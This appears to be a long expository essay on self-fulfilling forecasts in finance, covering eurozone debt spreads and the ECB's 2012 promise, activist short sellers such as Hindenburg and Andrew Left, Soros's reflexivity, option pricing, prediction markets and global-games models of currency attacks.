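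De Grauwe and Ji tested how closely government bond spreads followed government debt, measured against both GDP and tax revenue. For Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain, a significant part of the rise in spreads in 2010–11 had no connection with either measure. They attribute that part to self-fulfilling fear, which became very strong from the end of 2010.

Other causes may account for some of this unexplained part. Investors might have worried about the cost of rescuing Spanish or Irish banks, which does not appear in government debt until the government pays it. They might have feared that a country would leave the euro and repay them in a weaker currency. They may also have become less willing to take risks in general. Url found that changes in international investors' appetite for risk explained more than half of the variation in spreads.

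Investors may also have been wrong before the crisis rather than during it. The 2013 version of *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone* describes investors as neglecting high government debt for years before they began to worry about it. If Greece had paid too little interest in 2005, an accurate rate in 2011 would look excessive by comparison. Gärtner and colleagues' study is open to the same objection, which Nada Mora raised earlier about ratings in the Asian crisis.

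Bocola and Dovis, in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, tried to separate panic from weak finances by looking at the length of Italy's loans. A government that fears its lenders will refuse to renew has a reason to borrow for longer, so that less debt comes due at once. A government with weak finances tends to take shorter loans, because lenders charge it so much for long ones. They fitted a model to Italy's debt from 2008 to 2012 and attributed only 12% of its spreads to the risk of a self-fulfilling refusal to lend. That is much less than De Grauwe and Ji's results might suggest for Italy's neighbors. But the model includes only Cole and Kehoe's kind of crisis, and Calvo's interest-rate loop could have accounted for some of the rest.

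### The promise of July 2012

By the summer of 2012, the spreads on Italian and Spanish debt had passed 5 percentage points. On July 26, Mario Draghi, the president of the ECB, said in London that the bank was ready to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and added, "believe me, it will be enough". In September the ECB announced a program to buy the bonds of troubled euro countries, with no limit on the amount. Countries first had to accept the conditions of a European rescue, and none ever used the program.

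Interest rates fell anyway. Spain's ten-year rate dropped from more than 7.5% in late July 2012 to a little over 5% at the end of the year, and Italy's from about 6.5% to 4.5%. The two countries' finances did not improve enough to explain this, since their debts kept growing faster than their economies. The ECB's promise of unlimited purchases worked better than its earlier, limited ones. From 2010 it had spent more than €200 billion on the bonds of weaker countries without stopping the rise in rates for long.

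Calvo's model predicts this. In the example above, if a central bank promises to buy the government's bonds whenever the government would otherwise have to pay more than 5%, the government will never owe more than 105 and can always repay. Private lenders know this and lend at zero interest, so the central bank buys nothing. The promise works like deposit insurance in the Diamond–Dybvig model. Draghi's statement that his promise would be enough was an optimistic self-fulfilling forecast, backed by an institution that could create euros.

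That June, European leaders had also agreed to move toward joint supervision of their banks, and a Greek election had made it less likely that Greece would leave the euro. These events alone can't explain the timing, because Spanish rates kept rising until late July and then fell as soon as Draghi spoke. His promise may have worked by reducing the fear that countries would leave the euro, rather than the fear that they would default. Fear of an exit could also have been self-fulfilling, because people who expect a country to adopt a weaker currency move their money out of its banks, and the withdrawals make it harder for the country to stay in the euro.

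A more serious objection is that lenders may have expected the ECB to bear their losses. Suppose the government in the example would collect only 95 in the bad year. It would then default that year whatever lenders believed, and the correct amount to charge would be 143. If the central bank promised to buy the bonds at face value, lenders would accept 100, and the interest rate would fall to zero before the central bank bought any bonds. The government's finances would be no safer, and the central bank would lose its money three times in ten. If Bocola and Dovis are right that panic explained only a small part of Italy's spreads, an expected rescue may explain much of the fall in those spreads.

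The fall in rates is therefore strong evidence that lenders' expectations about the ECB mattered, but weaker evidence that Italy and Spain would have been sound if lenders had stayed calm. Distinguishing the end of a panic from an implicit subsidy would require evidence from a year when one of these governments needed the ECB's money, and neither had to ask for it.

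## Activist short sellers who profit when their forecasts are believed

Activist short sellers profit from the bad news they publish, whereas a rating agency makes no money when a government it has downgraded defaults. Short sellers bet that a company's shares will fall, then publish a report in which they argue that the shares are overpriced. If enough readers believe the report and sell, the price falls that day, whether or not the report is accurate.

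### What a campaign earns

To sell short, an investor borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to give back. The investor profits if the price has fallen in the meantime. An activist short seller publishes a report between the sale and the purchase.

Suppose an activist borrows 100,000 shares and sells them at $50 each, for $5 million. He then publishes a report accusing the company of inventing its sales. The price falls to $42 by the afternoon, and he buys the shares back for $4.2 million. He makes $800,000, before expenses of perhaps $100,000 for research and a few thousand dollars in borrowing fees. Two months later, an audit finds that the sales were real, and the price returns to $50. The activist keeps his profit, while shareholders who sold at $42 because of the report have lost $8 a share.

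If he had waited for the audit, he would have made nothing. But if the accusation had been true and the price had fallen to $10, waiting would have earned him $4 million. Ignoring costs, waiting earns more on average only if the accusation has more than a 20% chance of being true, so an activist who doubts his own report should buy back at once. A cautious activist who believes his report may also buy back at once, because a short seller's possible losses have no limit. The activist in this example would lose $10 million if the price rose to $150.

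*How Can Bad News Increase Price* reports that prices initially rose after about 30% of short attacks. One likely reason is a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces short sellers to buy back shares, which pushes the price up further.

### When a lower share price harms the company

A short seller's forecast that a share price will fall can come true simply because investors believe it and sell. The company itself loses no cash when investors trade its existing shares at a lower price, so a forecast that it will fail can fulfill itself only if the short seller's report or the lower price affects something the company depends on, such as its lenders or customers.

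Loans secured by shares can help a short seller's forecast come true. Suppose a company's founder has borrowed $100 million against $200 million of his shares, and the lender requires shares worth at least 1.5 times the loan. If the price halves, he must repay about $33 million or pledge another $50 million of shares. If he can do neither, the lender may sell the shares it holds, which pushes the price down further, and he may lose control of the company.

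In July 2018 an anonymous post questioned the solvency of Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farms. Its shares fell by 39% in a day because investors believed the post, but their belief did not make the company insolvent. In a 2021 settlement, the author admitted that the post contained false allegations.

A lower price can also mislead a company's managers. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) models a company whose managers watch its share price because traders may know things about demand or competitors that the managers don't. In the model, a trader with no information can profit by selling the shares and letting the managers draw the wrong conclusion.

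In a simplified example, a company has $100 million and a project that is equally likely to add $60 million or lose $40 million. The project is worth $10 million on average, so the managers would normally go ahead. A trader has an even chance of knowing how it will turn out. He buys the company's shares if he knows the project will succeed, and sells them if he knows it will fail or doesn't know either way. Managers who see him selling should therefore put the chance of a loss at two in three. At those odds the project would lose $6.7 million on average, so they cancel it.

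Before anyone trades, the company is worth $115 million on average. It will be worth $160 million if the trader has good news, which happens one time in four, and $100 million otherwise. A trader with no information can sell at a price based on $115 million if other people's buying hides his first sales. He then sells more until the managers notice and cancel the project, which leaves the company worth $100 million. He would have profited from $5 million of this $15 million fall even without the cancellation, because the market price reflected the chance that he had useful information, and he knows he has none. The other $10 million comes from the cancellation of a worthwhile project.

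The same trick fails with purchases. Suppose instead that the project will add $40 million or lose $60 million, so the managers would normally reject it. An uninformed trader who buys heavily can persuade them to invest, but this reduces the average value of the company, whose shares he now owns, from $100 million to $90 million. Wrongly investing and wrongly rejecting a project both make the company less valuable, so only a trader who has bet against it gains.

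Manipulation by selling works only when the decision is close. If the first project could lose only $20 million, the managers would go ahead despite the selling. The model fits accusations of accounting fraud less well, because managers presumably know whether they have faked the accounts, so a report of fraud should not mislead them. It could still mislead lenders, and Goldstein and Guembel note that their result also holds if a low share price makes it harder for the company to raise money. They also cite a 2006 model by Attari, Banerjee and Noe in which a falling price instead leads shareholders to intervene and improve the company.

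### Reports that reveal facts and reports whose effects fade

Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 American short-selling campaigns between 2006 and 2011. The short sellers were too small to correct an inflated price by trading alone and often had trouble borrowing shares, so they published their findings to persuade existing shareholders to sell. After the reports came out, trading and volatility jumped, and those shareholders sold. The number of people viewing the companies' official filings also rose sharply, which suggests that many readers checked the claims. Some may have checked and then sold mainly because they expected others to. Still, Ljungqvist and Qian describe short sellers who had spent heavily on research and whose reports corrected inflated prices.

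In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, examined 1,720 attacks published under pseudonyms against mid-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then sharply reversed. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per attack. The average distortion was small, since $12 million is only 0.6% of the value of a $2 billion company.

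The Japan Times (2022) reports that Mitts also found suspicious trading in stock options before the posts appeared on the investment website Seeking Alpha. He concluded that the authors were probably trading on the falls they were about to cause. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), he wrote that he had compared pseudonymous attacks with similar ones published under real names. Someone who repeatedly misleads readers under a real name should lose their trust, but a pseudonymous author can adopt another name.

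Carson Block, who founded the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, disputes this in *Distorting the Shorts* (2022). He argues that Mitts's own data show that investors largely considered the pseudonymous articles correct, and that the authors' trading did not drive the falls. Block earns his living from short selling, so he is not a neutral critic. But a recovery in the price does not prove that a report was false, since investors can also be wrong when they start buying again. *How Can Bad News Increase Price* also found that only about a third of the initial price falls fully reversed over the following quarter.

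### Wirecard and the case for short sellers

A share price can recover after an accurate accusation, as it did at Wirecard, a German payments company. In February 2016 a report under the pseudonym Zatarra accused Wirecard of enabling money laundering. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspected forgery at its Singapore office. Wirecard's shares lost more than a third of their value in about ten days, then regained most of the loss by the summer. In the meantime, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned new short positions in the shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against journalists and short sellers.

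In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor could not confirm that €1.9 billion of the company's cash existed. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency on June 25. Its lenders could cancel about €2 billion of loans if it failed to produce audited accounts.

After the 2019 articles, Wirecard still raised €900 million through a deal with the Japanese investor SoftBank and €500 million by selling bonds, so its critics did not cause its collapse by cutting off its funding. Investors' confidence could not have made the missing €1.9 billion real. The critics revealed facts, and they probably brought the failure forward by leading Wirecard to order a special audit, in which the auditors also could not verify important parts of its business.

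The case for short sellers is strongest when they find what a company's managers, shareholders and auditor have missed or hidden. Managers and shareholders usually benefit from a high share price, and the company pays its own auditor. Short sellers make money by exposing problems, and their profits pay for the research. Even Mitts told The Japan Times that "it's important to have bears". Pseudonyms can also protect honest authors, since Wirecard hired private investigators to follow its critics.

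*Short Selling and the Price Discovery Process* supports part of this defense, finding that prices on the New York Stock Exchange were more accurate when short sellers were more active. The study covers all short selling, most of which involves no public report, so it does not show that activists' claims are usually true. Goldstein and Guembel argue that their model justifies some restrictions on short selling. But a restriction can also protect a fraud, because investors could read BaFin's ban on shorting Wirecard as a sign that the regulator trusted the company.

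### Hindenburg and Adani

On January 24, 2023, the American firm Hindenburg Research accused the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, of stock manipulation and accounting fraud. Hindenburg forecast that shares in the group's main companies could fall by 85% even if readers ignored the fraud claims. It also warned that the companies had too much debt and that the group had pledged overpriced shares as collateral.

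The report came out just before Adani Enterprises, the group's flagship company, was due to sell about $2.5 billion of new shares. Buyers had agreed to pay at least 3,112 rupees a share, but the market price fell to about 2,130 on February 1, the day after the sale closed. Adani canceled the sale that night and returned the money. By then the group's listed companies had lost around $100 billion of market value. The share price had fallen as the report forecast, and the company lost new financing as a result.

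To stop the damage from spreading, the group's owners then repaid about $2.15 billion of share-backed loans by mid-March, which removed the risk that lenders would sell the shares. On March 2 the American investment firm GQG Partners bought $1.87 billion of shares in four of the companies. Adani Enterprises had regained its earlier share price by mid-2024, but some of the group's other companies still traded far below their earlier prices.

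The Adani Group survived, so it could withstand a large loss of confidence, at least with GQG's help. Its ports and power plants kept earning money whatever its share price. A company with the same debts and no outside investor might have fallen into the vulnerable range, where the report could have caused it to fail. But the group's survival is weak evidence of whether Hindenburg's accusations were true.

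In September 2025 the Indian market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, dismissed some of Hindenburg's allegations against Adani companies. Hindenburg had claimed that the companies hid loans to one another by routing the money through outside firms. The regulator found that these loans were not related-party transactions under the rules in force at the time, that the borrowers had repaid them with interest, and that there was no fraud in those transactions. The orders did not cover all of Hindenburg's allegations, and they relied partly on a definition of related-party transactions that India had since widened.

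Hindenburg said in 2024 that it had earned about $4.1 million from its bet against Adani, through an arrangement with an investor. That was less than 0.01% of shareholders' paper losses by early February 2023. Hindenburg had little financial reason to care how much of that loss was justified. It announced in January 2025 that it was closing.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

On June 1, 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted the activist short seller Andrew Left of one count of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud. It acquitted him on four other counts. Left, who ran Citron Research, was well known for his early criticism of the property developer China Evergrande and the drug company Valeant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* puts his profits from the scheme at more than $21 million,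 while The Irish Times' *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* (2026) reports at least $16 million.

One of Andrew Left's trades closely resembled the calculation above. Prosecutors said he shorted the streaming company Roku early on January 8, 2019, and called it "uninvestible" on Twitter at 9:41 a.m., according to The Straits Times' *Famed short-seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud*. The shares fell, and he made $700,000 that day. He also claimed to be watching the company "from the side", as if he had no money at stake.

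Left sometimes made optimistic forecasts too. *Activist Trader Andrew Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation for Online Commentary* (Herzinger, Bondi and colleagues, 2026) describes prosecutors' allegation that he bought options in a microchip company that would pay off if the share price rose soon, then predicted on Twitter that the shares would reach $165. He sold at about $150 to $153 and made almost $1 million. This kind of buying is unprofitable in Goldstein and Guembel's model, where the market price always reflects the company's expected value given the trading so far. But if followers trust a published forecast too much, they can push the price above that value long enough for the forecaster to sell.

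Herzinger and colleagues explain that the prosecution of Left relied on contradictions between his public statements and his private trades and opinions, and not mainly on proof that he had lied about the companies. Prosecutors also said he had given hedge funds advance notice of his reports in return for a share of their profits, and had hidden the payments with false invoices. The Irish Times quotes a message in which he compared profiting from followers' trades to taking "candy from a baby".

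Left testified that he believed what he published and knew of no rule against trading soon afterwards. He also argued that a duty to disclose his own trades would discourage people from sharing truthful information. His reports carried a warning that he might trade at any time. According to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, prosecutors replied that he should have said he would trade, because he already intended to. In the calculation above, the activist's plan to buy back the same day matters to readers, who might otherwise think he is betting on a fall to $10.

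In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* reported that the jury had used an outdated form and found Left guilty of an 18th charge that was never part of the trial. His lawyers have since asked for a new trial on other grounds, saying they could have discredited a key witness, the chief financial officer of Grand Canyon Education, if they had known about an investigation into trading in that company's shares. Nobody has publicly accused the witness of wrongdoing. Law Street Media's *When Wall Street's Watchdogs Become the Suspects*, from November 2026, lists arguments on the motion for December 1 and sentencing for December 8. Left faces up to 25 years in prison on the scheme count. He plans to appeal, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought a separate civil case against him.

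### What short sellers have to disclose

American rules do not specify how long someone must wait to trade after publishing an opinion about a company. In 2025 the short seller Andrew Left asked the SEC to clarify this, including whether an investor who predicts a price rise must wait several days, or until the shares reach a certain price, before selling. In 2020 Joshua Mitts and other law professors had asked the SEC to require anyone who announces a short position to tell the public promptly after closing it, but the SEC has not adopted their proposal.

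In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring investment managers to report large short positions every month. In August 2025 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider the rule's economic effects, and in December the SEC postponed compliance until January 2028. Even then, it would publish only the combined positions in each stock, several weeks late, so readers could not tell whether a particular author had bought back his shares within hours.

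The European Union requires investors to disclose short positions publicly once they reach 0.5% of a company's shares. For a company worth €10 billion, that threshold is €50 million, so an activist with a $5 million position would be well below it.

Some short sellers have changed their own warnings instead. Institutional Investor reports that Muddy Waters used to say it intended to start buying back "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication, and has now added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital tells readers to assume that it shorted heavily just before publishing and will buy back heavily just after. Readers who take these warnings seriously can infer from the short position only that the seller expects the price to fall that day, so they have to judge the accusation on its evidence.

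## Reflexivity in asset markets

A short seller's report can move a share price within minutes without changing the company's business. George Soros, the investor who bet against the pound in 1992, argues that prices often change the business too. He calls the two-way influence between market participants' beliefs and the facts those beliefs are about "reflexivity". He set out the theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and has since restated it in essays and lectures.

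Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, starts from the claims that investors' views of a market are always partly wrong and that investors change the market by acting on them. Their thinking has a "cognitive function", to understand the situation, and a "manipulative function", to change it to their advantage. An investor who thinks a company will grow may help it grow by buying its new shares, and the growth then seems to confirm the belief. By contrast, anyone can check a belief that it is raining against the weather, because the belief does not affect the weather.

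In Soros's account, a boom begins with a real trend and a misconception about it, which reinforce each other. In a property boom, banks lend more freely, which raises property prices. The banks mistakenly think the value of their collateral does not depend on their lending. Rising prices keep defaults low, which encourages more lending. When credit tightens, borrowers have to sell, and prices fall faster than they rose.

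Soros thinks banks made a similar mistake when they lent to countries like Brazil in the 1970s. Suppose a country owes $40 billion and has a GDP of $100 billion. Banks lend it another $10 billion, and the extra spending helps raise its GDP to $130 billion. Its debt has fallen from 40% of GDP to about 38%, so it looks safer to lenders even though it owes more.

### The mortgage trusts of 1970

Soros applied this idea in a 1970 report on American mortgage trusts, which raise money from shareholders and lend it to builders and property buyers. The trusts had to pay out most of their income to avoid corporate tax, so they grew mainly by borrowing and selling new shares. Analysts usually predict a company's earnings and then value its shares, but Soros pointed out that a trust's future earnings depended on what investors would pay for its shares.

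Suppose a trust has 100 shares and a book value (its assets minus its debts) of $10 a share, or $1,000 in total. If it sells 100 new shares at $20 each, it has $3,000 and 200 shares, so its book value rises to $15 a share. If it can get only $8 each for the new shares, its book value falls to $9 a share. The table shows what happens if investors always pay twice book value, the trust doubles its number of shares each time it sells more, and it earns 12% on its book value throughout.

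| Share sale | New shares | Price | Book value per share afterwards | Yearly earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | $10.00 | $1.20 |
| First | 100 | $20 | $15.00 | $1.80 |
| Second | 200 | $30 | $22.50 | $2.70 |
| Third | 400 | $45 | $33.75 | $4.05 |

The trust's earnings per share grow by 50% with each sale, but all the growth comes from new shareholders, who pay $45 in the third sale for shares with a book value of $33.75. Investors who wrongly credit the growth to skilled lending will think the high price is justified. Each sale has to raise three times as much money as the one before, so the process cannot last.

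Selling shares at a high price raises the trust's book value per share, but not all the way to that price. If the trust sells 100 new shares at a price P, its book value becomes 5 + P/2 dollars a share, which equals P only when P is $10. A larger sale narrows the gap but never closes it. Selling 900 shares at $20, for example, would raise book value to $19 a share. If its shares are worth their book value, the trust has only one correct price, unlike the vulnerable bank, which has two stable fixed points. The boom depends on investors also paying for growth that they expect to continue.

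Soros forecast that the trusts' popularity would feed a building boom, that they would make riskier loans as they grew, and that bad loans would eventually disappoint investors and end the process. He bought the shares and, a few years later, bet against them. Interest rates rose steeply in 1973 and 1974, many builders defaulted, and the trusts' shares collapsed.

George Soros's readers may have helped his forecast for mortgage trusts come true. He writes in *The Alchemy of Finance* that his report circulated widely and that the few existing trusts nearly doubled in price within about a month. New trusts then rushed to sell shares, and prices fell back almost as quickly. Soros thought the initial enthusiasm had helped to start the longer boom. But banks and insurance companies had their own reasons to set up trusts, so the boom would probably have happened without him.

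Mortgage trusts later grew in the same way. The CFA Institute describes how the trusts sold more shares after strong returns, while the Federal Reserve was buying large amounts of mortgage bonds. Some managers' pay depended on the size of the trust, so they had a reason to keep selling shares.

### How share prices change companies

Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, review how share prices can affect companies even though trading in existing shares brings them no money. Managers may learn from prices, as they do in Goldstein and Guembel's model of manipulation. If a company announces a takeover and its shares fall, for example, its managers may reconsider the deal. Prices also constrain managers whose pay depends on them, and lenders and regulators watch prices too.

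A price can be accurate without being useful. Bond and colleagues describe a model by James Dow and Gary Gorton that has two equilibria. In one, traders research a company's possible new project, and managers use the share price to decide whether to invest. In the other, traders expect no investment and do no research, so managers learn nothing from the price and don't invest. The share price correctly predicts the company's value in both cases, but the company may miss a good project in the second.

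These effects are hard to measure because a share price may fall before a company cuts investment only because investors saw the cut coming. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in another paper titled *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, looked for price falls unrelated to a company's prospects. When investors withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund may have to sell shares, which lowers their price. Edmans and colleagues used these sales to estimate that a fall in valuation from the upper to the lower quartile made a takeover 7 percentage points more likely, compared with an average likelihood of 6%.

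This estimate assumes that the funds' sales were unrelated to the companies' prospects. If they were, a mistaken belief that a company was worth little could change who owned it. But the buyer would be betting that the price was too low, so the belief would not be a self-fulfilling forecast of failure.

In an older study, Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that share returns explained little more about corporate investment once cash flow and sales were taken into account. They concluded that the stock market was something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues reply that prices may matter only occasionally but be very important when they do, like a pilot's instruments on a flight when they prevent a crash.

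### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

Economists' theories can also change markets. Soros gives the example of investors who trade differently because they believe that markets are efficient, though their trading does not necessarily make markets more efficient. In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied a more specific case, the Chicago Board Options Exchange. The exchange opened in 1973, the year that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their formula for pricing options.

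An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. The formula calculates its value from the share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price moves). In the exchange's early months, option prices often differed from the formula's values by 30% or more. Traders then began to carry sheets of calculated values onto the trading floor. They sold options priced above those values and bought options priced below them, which pushed prices toward the formula's values. By the mid-1980s the typical gap was only a few percent.

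The close fit ended with the stock market crash of October 1987, when traders began to charge more for protection against large falls. The formula assumes that a share's volatility is the same for every option on it. Since the crash, traders have typically priced options to sell a share at well below its current price as if volatility were higher than for options near that price. With an interest rate of zero, the formula values a three-month option to sell a $100 share for $90 at about $0.71 if volatility is 20% a year and about $2.02 if it is 30%.

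Option theory may have contributed to the 1987 crash. Many funds followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which used the theory to work out how many shares to sell as prices fell. Their selling probably made the fall worse, though by how much is disputed.

MacKenzie and Millo argue that the Black-Scholes formula came to match option prices partly because traders used it. Falling trading costs may also have improved the fit by making the formula's assumptions more realistic. The fit did not last after the 1987 crash, though this may be partly because traders learned that crashes were likelier than they had thought. Traders could not have made just any formula work for long, because those using a badly wrong one would have lost money.

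### Objections to Soros's theory

Soros's general theory is hard to refute. He says that positive feedback cannot go on forever, but that the turning point is "inherently unpredictable" and negative feedback can cut a boom short at any time. The theory is therefore compatible with a long boom, a short one or a boom that never starts. Soros concedes that it is "pseudo-scientific" by the standards of the philosopher Karl Popper, who required scientific theories to make claims that tests could prove false. He says the same of the efficient-market theory and defends his own by pointing to his trading record. That record may show that he is good at judging markets, but other investors could have made the same trades for different reasons.

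The theory is also older than its name suggests. The New York Review of Books notes that Victorian economists would have recognized Soros's booms and busts as "trade cycles", and Soros credits Merton and Keynes with earlier versions of the idea. His account is more useful when it specifies how a price changes a business, as it does for mortgage trusts, because investors can then check where the growth came from.

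Short sellers can profit by trading against false beliefs, but they may have to give up before the price falls. If a share worth $34 sells for $45, their selling should push the price down. After the third sale in the table, however, investors still paying twice book value would value the trust's shares at $67.50, and someone who had sold short at $45 would have lost $22.50 a share on paper.

Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang argue in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* that bad news tends to reach prices more slowly than good news. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, and only one trader knows that its next project will lose $20 million. She can profit by selling short if the project goes ahead. But if her selling lowers the price enough to warn the managers, they may cancel the project, and the company will still be worth $100 million. She may therefore decide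 not to sell, whereas a trader with good news has no such reason to hold back.

A falling price also normally attracts buyers, so it is hard to explain why investors would sell a share just because others are selling it. Bond and colleagues note that many commentators still think such runs are common. They describe a model in which selling by some investors gives others more reason to sell (strategic complementarity), because the company's financiers provide less money when its share price falls, which makes the company less valuable.

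Many forecasts are self-defeating. If investors believe that shares will fall by 30% next year, they sell now, so the whole fall may happen before then. Soros accepts that negative feedback is more common than positive feedback, so even by his account mistaken beliefs usually correct themselves.

### Prediction-market prices as focal points

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that donors, journalists and officials may coordinate around such prices. For example, after Joe Biden's poor debate on June 27, 2024, the implied probability on the Polymarket exchange that he would withdraw from the presidential race rose from about 19% to 50% by the next day. A donor who saw this might have held back money because other donors could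 see it too.

Nechepurenko expects a price change to have more influence if it lasts, most trading is in one direction, and many traders take part. He multiplies measures of these three features to get a "Signal Credibility Index" and applies it to the price of a contract on Donald Trump winning the election.

| Event in 2024 | Immediate price change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
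| Biden–Trump debate | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | 0.22 |

The index does not measure influence. Nechepurenko estimated parts of it from other researchers' descriptions and had no data on how donors or voters reacted. One-sided trading raises the score, but he acknowledges that it can also be a sign of manipulation in a small market. A high score does not show whether a forecast will fulfill or defeat itself. A candidate's apparent lead might attract donors but keep some supporters from voting. Nechepurenko accepts that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect.

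The best-known price may also be a poor forecast. Nechepurenko cites a study by Joshua Clinton and a colleague that covered more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election. It found that 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that limited how much each person could bet, predicted outcomes better than chance, compared with only 67% on Polymarket, the largest and most visible exchange. The exchanges differed in other ways, so this does not prove that betting limits improve accuracy. But it suggests that people may follow a forecast because it is famous, even when a more accurate one is available.

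### The Citrini essay of February 2026

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, AI had replaced many white-collar workers, unemployment had reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index had fallen by 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026). American shares fell sharply on Monday. *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) called the essay the primary reason for the selling, although Citrini had stated clearly that it was not a prediction.

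The fall had other possible causes. TheStreet reported that the financial media spent most of Monday blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs, though its own writer thought fear of AI mattered more. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that the essay might have partly caused the fall. Investors had also been selling shares exposed to AI before the essay appeared. *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.57% on February 12 as traders fled such shares.

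The essay therefore probably made Monday's fall worse, but the reports cannot show by how much. To separate its effect from the tariffs' effect, researchers would need to compare companies exposed to one threat but not the other. Some investors may have sold because the essay persuaded them, and others because they expected its many readers to sell.

Even if the essay caused the whole fall, its scenario did not come true that day, because lower share prices do not make AI better at office work. Fortune (2026) reported warnings that such panics could slow economic growth, which might happen if companies found it harder to raise money or households spent less. A fall lasting a few days would have little effect on either. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that week, so investors who had read the scenario soon had a prominent argument against it.

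## Why public announcements coordinate people

The Citrini essay, Schlesinger's interview and the rumors about Continental Illinois each reached many people at once, and those people knew that others had received the same news. Such statements can help people guess what others will do in a run or a currency attack, even if they reveal little about the bank or the currency.

### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A television broadcast comes close to creating common knowledge. Sending the same message privately to each viewer does not, because nobody can tell who else received it.

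Suppose a currency peg falls only if the share of traders who attack it exceeds its strength. A peg with a strength above 1 will survive even if every trader attacks. Say the true strength is 1.05, and each trader estimates it with an error of at most 0.02. Every trader then knows that the peg is safe. But a trader whose estimate is 1.05 can't rule out a true strength of 1.03. At that strength, another trader's estimate could be 1.01, and that trader couldn't rule out a strength of 0.99, at which the peg could fall.

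Each trader knows the peg is safe but can't be sure that the others know it. Each further step of reasoning, such as what the second trader thinks a third might believe, reduces the lowest strength that seems possible by another 0.04. After 26 steps it is below 0, where the peg would fall even without an attack. A public announcement that the strength is 1.05 would end these doubts if everyone believed it.

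### Private information and a single equilibrium

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) showed that such doubts can leave only one equilibrium. Economists call models of this kind global games. Morris and Shin wanted to explain the timing of attacks. Europe's pegs had been "ripe for attack" for at least two years before the crisis of 1992, and a theory with two equilibria does not explain why traders waited.

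In the simplest version, attacking costs c and pays 1 if the peg falls. If s lies between 0 and 1 and all traders know it exactly, there are two equilibria, as in Obstfeld's models. Suppose instead that each trader has a private estimate of s with a small random error, and attacks if the estimate is below some cutoff.

A trader whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between attacking and holding, so the attack must succeed with probability c. For this trader, the share of others who have lower estimates, and will therefore attack, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If s* is the strength below which pegs fall, the chance that this share exceeds s* is 1 − s*. Setting 1 − s* equal to c gives s* = 1 − c.

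In the earlier example, where an attack cost small traders 30% of what success would pay, this formula gives the cutoff of 0.7. No other equilibrium exists. Traders with very low estimates attack whatever the others do. Traders with slightly higher estimates expect many of those attacks, so they attack too, and the same reasoning applies to traders with still higher estimates. Similar reasoning works downward from traders whose estimates are so high that they would never attack, and the two chains of reasoning meet at the cutoff.

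Expectations still matter in this model. A peg with a strength of 0.5 would survive if nobody attacked, but it falls because traders expect one another to attack. But a sunspot has no effect, and anyone who knew s and c could predict the outcome. A tax that raised the cost of attacking from 0.3 to 0.5 would save pegs with strengths between 0.5 and 0.7.

Bank runs are harder to model than currency attacks. Attacking a peg never becomes less attractive as more people attack, but depositors gain less from joining a run once the bank has run out of money. In Diamond's example, the average gain from withdrawing instead of waiting falls from about 1.27 when 78 people withdraw to 1 when all 100 do. Goldstein and Pauzner still proved that the cutoff in their model is the only equilibrium. A bank that promises more to early withdrawers raises the cutoff and makes runs more likely, so it should promise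 somewhat less than in Diamond and Dybvig's contract.

### Adding a public forecast

Suppose all traders also see the same published forecast of the peg's strength. The forecast and the private estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The precision of each is 1 divided by the square of its typical error (its standard deviation). The equilibrium is then unique, whatever the forecast, if

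public precision / √(private precision) ≤ √(2π), or about 2.5.

If the typical private error is 0.1, private precision is 100 and its square root is 10. Public precision can then be at most about 25, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. If the public forecast is more precise than that, there can again be several equilibria.

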